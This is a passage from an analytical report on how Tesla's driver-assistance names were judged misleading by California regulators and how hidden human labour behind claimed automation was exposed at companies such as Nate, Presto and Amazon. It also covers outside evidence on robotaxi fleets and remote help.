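The judge also considered surveys. A poll by an expert Tesla hired found that the names had at least partly confused roughly a third of buyers about what the systems could do, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. Electrek doesn't give the questions or the sample, so the figure is hard to compare with others. Tesla could fairly answer that most buyers understood, but a third is a large share to be confused about whether they have to watch the road.

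### A smaller penalty and a change of wording

On November 20, 2025, the judge proposed suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days. She decided against ordering Tesla to compensate buyers because the case had not established how much money anyone had lost. The DMV adopted her findings on December 16 but reduced the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days.

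The judge was harsher about "Full Self-Driving" than about "Autopilot", but the deadline applied to "Autopilot" because Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Roy and Kirkham (2025) reported in *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* that the DMV narrowed its focus after Tesla made changes during the proceedings.

This is a little hard to reconcile with the DMV's position in 2022, when it said that a contradictory disclaimer doesn't fix the original claim. The new name still contains both a claim and its contradiction. The best justification is probably that readers can miss a disclaimer further down a web page, while "(Supervised)" appears wherever the name is written, though people will surely drop it in conversation.

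Tesla ended Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing*. On February 17, the California DMV confirmed that the company had stopped using the term in its California marketing and would keep both licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

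By then Tesla had sued. In a complaint dated February 13, it asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labels Tesla a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla mainly argues that the DMV never proved that any consumer was actually confused. To win on that ground, it would have to persuade the court that the judge was wrong about what the DMV needs to prove.

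Private plaintiffs have a harder task than regulators, who can act on what an advertisement would probably lead people to think. Buyers suing as a group must show that they all saw it. In a separate case, Tesla buyers say the company misled them by stating on its website that cars sold since October 2016 contained the hardware needed for full self-driving. A federal judge let thousands of Californian buyers sue as a group, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out that order in October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The three appeals judges said there were too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying. They did not decide whether the hardware statement was false, and the case continues.

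### What people take the names to mean

The best-known test of names comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. For *What's in a Name?* (2019), Eric Teoh surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, telling them the names but not the makers. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33% thought so for any of the other four: Audi and Acura's Traffic Jam Assist, Cadillac's Super Cruise, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. About 6% thought it would be all right to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

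Respondents were not told who made each system, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the product names, though many people would have recognized "Autopilot" as Tesla's and remembered what they had heard about it. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving, but most people did not guess this from its name.

In 2022, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of three of these systems, roughly 200 for each. Of these, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. With groups of this size, each figure could be off by several percentage points, so the gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot is much less certain than the gap between either of them and ProPILOT Assist. If names were the main cause, we would expect Autopilot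 to have the highest figure by a wide margin. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which may have influenced its users more than its name did. People who want to hand over the driving may also be more likely to choose these cars.

By contrast, after German regulators called the name "Autopilot" misleading, Tesla responded in 2016 with a survey in which 98% of its German customers understood the feature's function and limits (Korosec, 2016, *Tesla to Germany*). *Awareness and utilization of the Autopilot* (Weßner, 2016) describes the method, a three-minute online interview with 675 Tesla owners over five days. The sample is large enough, but owners are the wrong group for a dispute about advertising because they have seen the warnings and used the car. The survey is decent evidence that owners could give the right answer when asked, but almost no evidence of what the name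 suggests to someone who hasn't bought a Tesla.

General surveys of the public have the opposite problem, because most respondents have never used the product. In one US survey, reported by Automotive Fleet, 33% of people said even a car with "full self-driving capability" would need constant attention, and 24% believed they could already buy a car designed to let them take their eyes off the road. The second belief is now partly correct, because Mercedes-Benz has a Level 3 permit in California. Asianet Newsable reported that in another survey, of more than 8,000 people, nearly half called the name "Autopilot" misleading. Those respondents were judging how other people understand the name, and probably understood the feature correctly themselves.

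None of these surveys measured what drivers did on the road. Drivers who think they may look away might still pay attention because the car keeps warning them, and some who know the rule might ignore it after a hundred uneventful trips. People also have reasons to tell an interviewer they behave responsibly. Better evidence would come from cameras or sensors that record where drivers look, ideally with the same system tested under two different names.

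Tesla recently created something close to that experiment. In October 2026 it began using the name "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites for what it had called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", according to The Munich Eye's *Tesla renames driving software in Europe amid criticism*. The company could compare how often European drivers got warnings to pay attention before and after the change. The comparison would be valid only if the software and its warnings stayed the same, and new owners should be analyzed separately, since existing owners already know the product by its old name.

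### Other ways to regulate the words

California now has a law aimed at names like Tesla's, Senate Bill 1398, which took effect in January 2023. It forbids manufacturers and dealers from naming or describing a partial automation feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe it makes the car autonomous. Sellers must also give buyers a separate notice of what the feature does and its limits, but this notice does not excuse a misleading name. Tesla's challenged advertisements dated from 2021 and 2022, before the law took effect, so the original accusation relied on older rules. By the 2025 hearing, the DMV was also citing the new law, according to Trellis.

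The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two marketing offences, one for using protected terms and one for confusing people about what a vehicle can do. In China, the industry ministry told carmakers at a meeting in April 2025 to stop using certain terms in advertisements, a few weeks after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car with driver assistance.

| Rule | What it restricts | What decides whether a company broke it |
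|---|---|---|
| California's older advertising rules | Untrue or misleading statements about vehicles | What a reasonable consumer would believe |
| California's SB 1398 | Names and descriptions of partial automation | Whether a reasonable person would think the car is autonomous |
| UK Act, protected terms | Words that ministers put on a list | Whether the government has authorized the vehicle as self-driving |
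| UK Act, confusing marketing | Marketing of vehicles without that authorization | Whether it is likely to make people think the vehicle can safely drive itself |
| China's 2025 instruction | Terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" for driver assistance | Whether the advertisement uses the term |

A ban on listed words is easy to enforce, because nobody has to argue about what consumers think, but it is also easy to avoid. A ban on "self-driving" would not cover "Autopilot", and companies can invent new names faster than a government can add them to the list. California's broader test covers any name, but the DMV took from 2021 to 2025 to apply it to two. The UK combines the two methods, which seems sensible, but in 2025 the government was still consulting on the list of protected terms and planned to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.

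The UK approach is also the only one that would make a word useful as evidence of autonomy. To authorize a vehicle, the government must be satisfied that it can travel safely and legally with its own equipment in control and with nobody, in the car or elsewhere, monitoring it in order to step in immediately. A buyer who sees a protected term could then infer that an official had examined those points, though the examination would be only as good as the evidence behind it. A vehicle sold under the term could still receive remote advice.

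### What a ruling about a name establishes

The California decision establishes that Tesla claimed more in its advertising than in its own description of the product. The DMV did not have to measure how well the cars drove, because both sides agreed that the cars needed supervision. This kind of case can be brought against a company that makes a stronger claim to customers than to its regulator, because the investigator can compare the two.

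For the same reason, the outcome doesn't show how often a driver has to intervene. "Supervised" accurately describes both a system that needs correcting every mile and one that needs it every 10,000 miles. Tesla satisfied the DMV by changing its wording, and the driver's job stayed the same. In October 2026 Tesla was using "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe and still "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its US website, as TMTPost's *特斯拉弃用“自动驾驶”命名，以争取欧洲监管批准* noted. It changed the European name to help win approval there, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026), so the difference in names reflects what regulators will accept.

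One name can also cover very different amounts of human help. According to Roy and Kirkham, in December 2025 Tesla was using Full Self-Driving in customers' cars under a driver's supervision, in new cars that drove unsupervised from the assembly line to delivery lots at some factories, and in Austin robotaxis with safety monitors and remote support. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that the robotaxis run a different version of the software from customers' cars. The DMV's finding concerns the product that customers bought, so it does not prove that the robotaxis cannot drive themselves.

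The DMV would have had a much harder case if Tesla had insisted that its customers' cars needed no supervision. The DMV would have had to find out what people were doing while the system ran, as prosecutors must in fraud cases about concealed workers.

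## How hidden human labour has been exposed

In April 2025, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They allege that he told investors his software placed orders by itself, when contractors in the Philippines were typing them in. Other companies use people in ways that are consistent with their advertising.

### Four jobs for the people behind the software

Suppose an app promises to buy a pair of trainers from any online shop with one tap. The people behind it could be doing any of these jobs:

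- Substitution: a contractor opens the shop's website and types in the order, and the software gets the credit.
- Checking: the software fills in the order, and a person approves or corrects every one before it goes through.
- Exception handling: the software places most orders alone, and a person takes over when it gets stuck.
- Labelling: the software places the order, and a person later marks up a recording of it to train the next version.

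Whether the job contradicts the company's claim depends on the wording.

| Job | "Places orders without human help" | "Places most orders without human help" | "Uses AI to place orders" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | False | False | False |
| Checking | False | False | True |
| Exception handling | False | True | True |
| Labelling | True | True | True |

How autonomous a system is depends on whether a person acted before the customer got the result, and whether the customer would have got it without that person's help. Labelling happens afterwards, so it doesn't affect the result. A remote assistant who only responds when a robotaxi requests help is handling exceptions.

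In practice, one worker can do several of these jobs, and a single correction can both fix an order and become training data. "Exception" is also the wrong word if people step in most of the time.

### Nate

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 and raised more than $40 million for it. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) quotes his pitch that the app was "able to transact online without human intervention". Prosecutors allege that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed purchases by hand. Nate also used contractors in Romania, according to court documents quoted in *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* (Combs, 2025).

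The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US investment law, sued Saniger at the same time. According to its complaint, SEC (2025), an investor asked him in February 2020 for the "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger answered that success ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% for the customers and websites Nate was targeting. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually every order at the time.

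The lower range in his answer excluded problems such as declined cards and assumed a user base that represented "the entire world", which Nate did not have. The investor would have learned more by asking how many orders customers had placed the previous month and how many of those a person had helped process.

A successful test is very weak evidence of autonomy if the company knows who is testing. The same investor had tried the app, and the purchase appeared to work. But according to the SEC, Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through. The SEC says he also gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so workers could promptly complete any orders those people placed later.

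Saniger also told another investor that an order took ten seconds on average. Outsiders could have checked this claim more easily, because a person can hardly enter a name, address and card number that fast. They could have timed a few dozen orders placed under unfamiliar names, though slow orders might only have meant slow software.

Nate's internal dashboard displayed its automation rate, but prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to it and called the data a trade secret. Several robotaxi companies give the same reason for withholding their rates of remote help, so secrecy alone is weak evidence of hidden human labour. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, an employee told Saniger in a Slack message that Nate's automation rate was "essentially zero".

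That autumn Nate began using bots, which completed a significant share of orders without manual work. These were simple programs that could buy only from websites they had been set up for. The SEC treats them as further evidence against Saniger because he had promised investors something more advanced. But a simple bot can complete an order without human help just as a neural network can, so the claim of "no human intervention" was becoming partly true, even though "our AI does it" was, on the SEC's account, still false.

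In June 2022 the news site The Information questioned Nate's use of AI. *The First Real Test* (2026), a review of the case by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that Saniger then allegedly said people were needed only for payment risk, data labelling, training and certain "edge cases". The government alleges instead that people did the work Nate attributed to its AI. Nate failed to raise its next funding round and closed in January 2023.

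Saniger has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $250,000 bond, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). Neither case had reached trial by June 2026, when Quinn Emanuel listed a September deadline for pretrial motions in the criminal case and a status conference on November 5. The firm calls it the first case about AI disclosures to head towards a trial instead of a settlement. All the claims above about what happened inside Nate are still allegations.

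### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold a voice system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. Between October 2022 and May 2023, it claimed in five filings that the system eliminated human order taking. SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) explains what happened when a customer spoke to the version built on Presto's own technology:

1. Software converted the customer's speech to text.
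2. The text appeared on the screen of an agent at an off-site location, often in the Philippines or India.
3. The agent entered the order.
4. Software converted the confirmation to audio and played it to the customer.

Human agents entered every order in the earlier version of Presto's system. In June 2023 Presto began to pilot a more advanced version that could complete some orders alone, but agents still had to enter about 70% of orders. Both versions did use speech recognition, so it would have been true to say that the system "uses AI to take orders", but the claim that it "eliminates human order taking" was false for both.

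Presto also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. It counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order that an agent in Manila typed in could still count as having no intervention. Presto later disclosed that the average for its own technology was 85% even by this definition. At a typical restaurant using the original version, staff would therefore have stepped in on about 15 of every 100 orders, and remote agents on all 100. Readers can't interpret an intervention rate without knowing whose interventions it includes.

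Executives knew the terms were a problem. In January 2023, one warned that Presto was advertising over 95% accuracy without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work and all orders are processed by humans". That was slightly exaggerated, because the system did use speech recognition, but it was more accurate than the filings.

Some of Presto's units ran on technology from a supplier, Hi Auto, which also used human agents to some extent. The SEC found that Presto had no adequate basis for its claim about these units either, because it didn't know in detail how much human help they needed. A company can therefore make a false or baseless claim about the labour of people it doesn't employ.

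Presto corrected its statements in stages, and only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. In October 2023 it disclosed that remote agents entered and corrected orders. In November it said that over 70% of orders needed an agent. Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus* contrasted this with Presto's August claim that the system took over 95% of orders "without any human intervention". In December Presto added that the 70% applied only to the few pilot sites and that agents were involved in every order at most of the other sites, so the November figure had also made the system look more autonomous than it was.

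In January 2025, the SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the law but did not fine it, after considering its poor finances and its cooperation. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. The main charge required only negligence, so the SEC did not have to prove intent to deceive investors. By then Presto had sold its assets to a group of investors, and the business continues as Presto Phoenix (Mira, 2025, *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*).

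### Air AI and work left to the customer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Air AI in August 2025. The company sold telephone sales software that it said could do a full-time agent's entire job without being "trained, managed or motivated". According to the complaint (FTC, 2025), buyers had to write answers in advance for every question a caller might ask, and the software often failed at basic functions such as placing calls or recording email addresses.

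One buyer spent months trying to build an agent that could answer questions about a few house floor plans. The agent read aloud parts of its script that were not meant to be spoken, hung up on people, and made up answers to questions he had not prepared for.

The FTC's allegations about Air AI's product concern bad software, not secret staff, although the case is sometimes grouped with those involving concealed workers. Customers did the human labour themselves, and each discovered this on trying to use the product. That labour still counts against Air AI's claim, because "without having to be trained" covers setting up the software as well as the calls.

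In March 2026 Air AI and its owners agreed to a settlement that bans them from selling business opportunities (MLex's *Air AI, owners settle with US FTC over allegedly deceptive practices* (2026)). The FTC says that the $18 million judgment is largely suspended because they cannot pay it, and that the operators will pay $50,000. The case was mostly about promises of earnings and refunds, so we can learn little from its outcome about how autonomous the software was.

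A Delaware ruling in 2026 may make it easier to sue over false autonomy claims. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) explains that companies that attract investment by presenting their AI as a working product may be liable if it isn't one, and cannot always dismiss such statements as sales talk. Quinn Emanuel mentions a 2026 federal indictment in Brooklyn involving a company that claimed to sell AI automation, but the alleged lies were about its finances.

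### Amazon's Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and shelf sensors to work out what shoppers take, and charges them after they leave. In April 2024, when Amazon was removing the system from many of its own grocery stores, a story spread that 1,000 people in India had been watching shoppers and ringing up their purchases.

The source, an article The Information had published almost a year earlier, was more careful than the later versions. Its reporter, Theo Wayt, wrote in *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* that over 1,000 staff in India were working on the system in mid-2022, labelling video and double-checking some transactions. The system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50, according to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the reporting.

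The 700 reviews per 1,000 purchases may have covered fewer than 700 purchases, although many people took the figure to mean that staff reviewed 700 of every 1,000. Wayt told KUOW's *Is Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' technology powered by AI* that the count could include reviews of a shopper picking something up and putting it back. One visit might also produce several reviews. Staff therefore reviewed at most 700 of every 1,000 purchases, or 350 if each reviewed purchase needed two reviews on average. The volume of reviews was still 14 to 35 times Amazon's target.

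Amazon (2024) called reports that the system relied on people watching from afar "untrue". It said that the software generates receipts automatically, and that staff label shopping data to improve the software but do not watch live video to generate receipts. Jon Jenkins, the executive in charge, added in a statement to Futurum Group's *Amazon Under Fire* that staff also validate "a small portion of shopping visits" from recorded clips.

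Amazon convincingly denies that people watched shoppers live, but Wayt's account doesn't allege that they did. Its answer about the reviews is less complete, because it did not say how large "a small portion" was. A small portion in 2024 could be consistent with 700 reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022 if the software had improved.

The timing of the receipts is the best evidence of what the reviewers were doing. KUOW reported that receipts often arrived hours after the shopper had left because a reviewer was checking the footage. If so, the reviewers did more than label data, since they were involved before the customer got the result. Most likely, the software produced most receipts alone and held back the doubtful ones for a person to check, which is exception handling at a far higher rate than Amazon wanted. That would contradict a claim that no human was involved in any purchase, but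 it wouldn't mean that the cameras were a sham.

Amazon has since decided to close its Go and Fresh stores. In its announcement, Amazon said that Just Walk Out was operating in more than 360 locations run by other companies.

### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

Builder.ai, a London company once valued at $1.5 billion, promised to make building an app as easy as ordering a pizza, with help from an AI called Natasha. Soon after the company collapsed in May 2025, news outlets including Mashable and India's Business Standard reported that the AI had been human engineers, 700 of them in India by most accounts.

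Orosz (2025), who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, rejected the story in *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* after talking to several engineers who had worked at the company. They told him that Builder.ai had built a code generator on top of Claude and other language models. He also thought it would have been silly by 2024 to have hundreds of developers pretend to be an AI. Speed is one reason to agree with him, because a language model returns a page of code in seconds, while an engineer might need an hour to write it, and adding more engineers would not close that gap.

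Former employees might want to defend their own work, but these knew how the product was built, and the viral story offered no comparable evidence. A 2019 Wall Street Journal report is harder to dismiss. DealStreetAsia's *Builder.ai faked revenue with India's VerSe Innovation through round-tripping* recalls its finding that human engineers did most of the company's coding. Orosz's sources could still be right, since the company could have employed many programmers to build customers' apps, exaggerated what its software did in 2019, and later built a real code generator. The company's founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, denies that Natasha had little or no automation, and BusinessCloud (2025) amended an article to include his denial.

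The official investigation seems to be about Builder.ai's finances. *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in US for Auditor Communications* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that US investigators were seeking a former finance chief's communications with the company's auditor. Builder.ai is also accused of inflating its sales by exchanging invoices of nearly equal value with an Indian company, VerSe, whose co-founder called the allegations "baseless and false" (Storyboard18, *Builder.ai accused of faking millions in sales through Dailyhunt-owner VerSe dealings*). A company can deceive people about its revenue and still have working software, so Builder.ai's collapse is not evidence for the claim about the 700 engineers.

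### Humanoid robots

At a Tesla event near Los Angeles in October 2024, Optimus humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests. Elon Musk introduced them without mentioning that people were helping to run them. Guests posted videos, and in one, a robot told a guest that a human was assisting it. Bloomberg reported that Tesla staff had controlled some of the robots' actions remotely, though the robots could walk by themselves. People were impressed that the robots could hold a conversation and hand over a drink, so the remote operators were doing much of the work that the audience credited to the machines.

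The robot maker 1X has been more open about using human operators. When it began taking orders in October 2025 for NEO, a $20,000 household robot, it told buyers that a company operator could remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned, at times the owner had approved. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch, a person remotely operated it for every task she saw it do.

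A remote operator who loads the dishwasher is doing the task in place of the robot, which is substitution. But 1X says that people will sometimes operate NEO, the robot it sells, so it isn't contradicting itself. The sessions also give the company data for training NEO to do the same chores alone. A buyer would still want to know what share of the chores operators do, and whether that share falls.

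### Which records exposed the labour

The cases depended on different kinds of evidence, and each kind has its own gaps.

| Record | Where it mattered | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal dashboard | Nate | The automation rate over time | The company defines the rate and controls access |
| Internal messages | Nate, Presto | What managers knew, and when | People exaggerate and use terms loosely |
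| Corrected public filings | Presto | The company's own admission | They may come only after an investigation starts |
| Accounts from former staff | Builder.ai | How people and software divided the work | Staff may see only part of it, or have an interest in the story |
| Customers' experience | Air AI, Just Walk Out | What the product did, and how fast | Slow software and human work can look the same |
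| Payroll and contractor invoices | Not quoted by the SEC in either the Nate or the Presto case | How many people worked, and for how long | They may not show what the people did |

Internal messages are the best evidence of deception because they show that someone knew the claim was wrong. A dashboard is better evidence of autonomy if its definitions are sound, a condition that matters because Presto's non-intervention rate would have looked excellent on a dashboard.

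Whistleblowers are less reliable than one might expect, because employees may not know about the hidden work. Saniger allegedly told the engineers working on automation not to discuss its progress with other staff, so most of Nate's employees could not see how little the AI did. Many of them could have sincerely told a journalist that the app was automated. The contractors who typed in the orders knew that people were doing the work, but they were thousands of miles from the investors.

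Events outside a company's control can also reveal its hidden workers. Combs reports that Saniger came under scrutiny after a natural disaster struck the Philippines. If a service that supposedly runs on software in New York slows down whenever a storm hits a particular foreign city, the simplest explanation is that people in that city are doing the work.

### Why the cases do not show how common it is

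The number of cases doesn't show whether hidden labour is rare or common, because nobody knows the chance of being caught. Suppose 1,000 companies claim their products work without people, and regulators bring two cases over hidden labour. If regulators catch one offender in ten, about 20 companies are hiding workers, or 2%. If they catch one in 100, about 200 are, or 20%.

The known cases are also a biased sample. Nate's customers had little reason to complain, because their orders arrived. The alleged victims were investors, and the SEC became involved because the case concerned shares. A company that funds itself, or that misleads only its customers, is less likely to attract that kind of attention. Prosecutors also prefer clear cases, such as an automation rate of zero, to disputes over whether 20% of orders counts as "exceptions".

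The sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky told KUOW that hiding human labour can raise a company's valuation by making investors believe it has powerful AI and low costs. But widely shared stories about hidden labour encourage people to assume that humans secretly do the work behind every AI product. The Builder.ai story spread widely before Orosz checked it.

Hidden human labour can also go undiscovered if the company later succeeds. If Nate's AI had started working in 2021, its investors might have made money, and nobody would have had much reason to ask who placed the orders in 2020.

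## What riders, trackers and breakdowns show from outside

Investigators learned about the hidden workers at Nate and Presto mainly from the companies' own messages, dashboards and filings. Riders and bystanders don't have such records, but robotaxis drive on public streets, where anyone can film them, note their number plates and time how long they take to arrive. These observations are good evidence about employees in or near the car, but show almost nothing about remote staff unless something goes wrong.

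| What an outsider can observe | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An employee in the car | Whether anyone from the company is on board | How often that person has to act |
| A following car | That staff may be close by | Whether its occupants can control the robotaxi |
| Number plates | A minimum fleet size | How many cars nobody has photographed |
| Service area | Where the company accepts bookings | How much help the cars need there |
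| Waiting times | Roughly how many cars are out | Whether a long wait means few cars or many customers |
| A stalled car | That the car did not proceed | Why it stopped, and who got it moving again |

The table omits remote sessions because outside observers can't reliably detect them. A car that pauses while a remote assistant studies its camera feeds looks the same from the pavement as one that pauses while its own software computes its next move.

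### Counting Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla doesn't publish the size of its robotaxi fleet. Most public counts come from Robotaxi Tracker, a website run by Ethan McKanna. According to Electrek, he was a 19-year-old engineering student at Texas A&M University when he began tracking the service.

Robotaxi Tracker uses volunteer reports and automated wait-time checks, according to its *Methodology*. Volunteers who spot a robotaxi submit its number plate with at least one photograph, and administrators check each submission for errors and duplicates. Riders can also log their trips, with a screenshot as proof. Software checks Tesla's booking system for customer wait times at fixed points in the service area. In December 2025, McKanna told Electrek that his server checked about ten points every five minutes.

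The site uses the quoted waiting times to estimate how many cars are out. It converts each wait into the distance a car could cover in that time, then calculates an upper and a lower limit on the number of cars. The upper limit is the smallest number of cars, placed at the sampled points, that could reach every point within its quoted wait. The lower limit is the largest number of points so far apart that no single car could reach any two of them within the quoted waits. The estimate is the geometric mean of the two limits, so limits of 4 and 9 give √(4 × 9) = 6 cars.

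This method can't distinguish a small fleet from a busy one. The site also records "high demand" messages and errors as unavailable service. In one week of December 2025 it recorded the Austin service as unavailable about 60% of the time, which could mean the cars were off the road or all taken. A shortage of cars is the likelier explanation, because someone who had watched the depot told Electrek he believed only one to five cars were out at a time. An earlier count found 32 different cars, usually with fewer than ten running at once. Elon Musk had forecast 500 by the end of 2025.

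The first official check came on May 28, 2026, when new Texas rules required companies to register their automated vehicles. Tesla registered 42 and Waymo 577, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the tracker had listed 39 Teslas running without a safety monitor, 27 of them in Austin, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* (2026). The two counts cover different categories of car, but the volunteers' count was roughly the right size.

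Tesla's service area grew much faster than its fleet. In June the company announced that rides without monitors covered the whole Austin metropolitan area, with only about 20 cars in service, according to 刘 (2026), in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*, an article in China's National Business Daily. The wider boundary means Tesla is willing to send its cars to more places. But 20 cars make few trips in any one part of a metropolitan area, so the boundary is weak evidence of how well they drive there.

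The tracker's count was far off that summer. In August it showed 28 active cars without monitors across six markets in Texas and Florida. McKanna then identified 54 in Austin alone, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. He said some of the site's figures had lagged and he had changed their sources. A chart of those numbers would show the fleet doubling within days, even though part of the increase came from better counting. McKanna had also spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team, which doesn't make his figures wrong but is a reason to want a second count.

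The 54 cars had given 170 logged rides over two weeks. If every car in a fleet of *N* were equally likely to give each ride, 170 rides would involve about *N*(1 − e^(−170/*N*)) different cars. That equals 54 when *N* is about 57, so riders had probably used most of the cars in regular service. The fleet would be larger than this estimate if some cars worked in areas where few people use the tracker.

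By September, the choice of count mattered enormously. On September 3, the day Tesla launched the Cybercab, The Texas Tribune (2026) cited the tracker's figure of more than 200 unsupervised cars across Texas and Florida. Less than three weeks later, Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*, gave four figures for the Texas fleet:

| What the figure counts | Cars |
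|---|---|
| Registered with the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles | 476 |
| Matched to a number plate that someone saw on the road | 265 |
| Seen in the previous 30 days | 179 |
| Seen carrying passengers in Austin in the previous seven days | 8 |

Lambert is right that a registered car may not be on the road. But he treats the tracker's last figure, eight cars, as the size of the active fleet, when it is only a minimum. The count had fallen from more than 100 in early September, and the number of observers had fallen too. Tesla had invited many influencers to the launch, and they posted videos of their rides and then left the city. If a car in service has a one in ten chance of appearing in the tracker in a given week, eight sightings imply about 80 cars.

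Fleet size matters when judging claims of autonomy because a company can easily supervise a small fleet remotely. Waymo has too few remote staff to watch every moving car, but Tesla could assign one person to each of 20 or 50 cars without hiring many people. The Next Web notes that Tesla doesn't disclose how many cars each remote worker covers.

### After the monitors left the cars

When Tesla's service opened in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat on every ride. Fortune (2025) reported the next day that it was unclear what influence these employees had over the car, or whether someone sometimes drove it remotely.

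Tesla started removing the monitors in January 2026. Musk celebrated the first rides without them in Austin, but Hawkins wrote in *Tesla is finally doing unsupervised robotaxi rides* that it was unclear how many people would be able to take one. Tesla did not remove the monitors in Miami until July. In August, all 170 Austin rides that the tracker logged over two weeks ran without a monitor.

This is good evidence for the claim that nobody from Tesla was on board. A passenger would almost certainly notice an employee in the next seat, and other riders posted similar accounts on Reddit and X. Dividing three by the number of trips gives an upper limit of about 1.8% for the share of Austin rides that had a monitor in those two weeks, if the logged rides were typical.

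A following car would be much easier to miss, because a car that stays behind for a mile looks like ordinary traffic. Riders could check by filming through the rear window and comparing number plates across many trips. The same plate behind several robotaxis would be strong evidence of a following car, though it would not show whether the people inside could stop the robotaxi. A company that moves its monitors from the passenger seat to a following car still needs at least one employee for every robotaxi, even though a video of the empty front seats looks like a breakthrough.

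"Unsupervised" in these counts means only that no employee is on board. In August a passenger filmed a robotaxi stuck at a kerb extension marked with plastic posts. The car crept forward, reversed, crept forward again and drove through the posts. Reddit users identified the corner from a building in the frame, and Google Street View images showed the posts had been there since at least February 2024.

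Outsiders had therefore established from one clip where the incident happened, what the car hit and how long the obstacle had stood there. They could not establish whether a remote operator had approved the manoeuvre, because the car's hesitation was equally consistent with waiting for an operator's response and with the software revising its plan.

### Three videos and a federal petition

Video from the street can also prompt an official inquiry. On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA opened a file on October 9 with a summary, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which lists three links to video footage as the petitioner's evidence. The summary counts four incidents, none of them a crash. Three are social media reports, and the fourth is probably the petition itself.

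NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate. It has 120 days from receiving the petition, or until about January 21, 2027, to decide (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

Speed is one of the easier things to check from a video. If a car takes four seconds to travel between two landmarks 60 metres apart, it is moving at 15 metres per second, or about 34 mph. If the car was in a school zone, an investigator also needs to confirm that the zone was active at the time, which may require the date and hour of the recording.

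The videos can't show who was driving, but Tesla told Senator Markey that its remote drivers can't exceed 10 mph, which is below normal school-zone limits. If that is true, the software was driving during any speeding. The petition is then evidence of how well the system drives, but little evidence of how much help it gets.

NHTSA's estimate that the petition covers about 1,000 vehicles is not a reliable fleet count. The agency used the same round number in September for the Cybercab alone, when Texas had 67 registered. Lambert suspects the figure reflects the number of vehicles Tesla is registering, many of which are not in service.

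### The San Francisco power cut

A breakdown can work as a natural experiment, in which an event outside the company's control changes a condition the cars normally rely on. Outsiders don't notice remote help that arrives within seconds, but when it is slow to arrive, the cars that need it stand still in public.

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. People filmed Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights with hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of intersections, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city and suspended service that evening.

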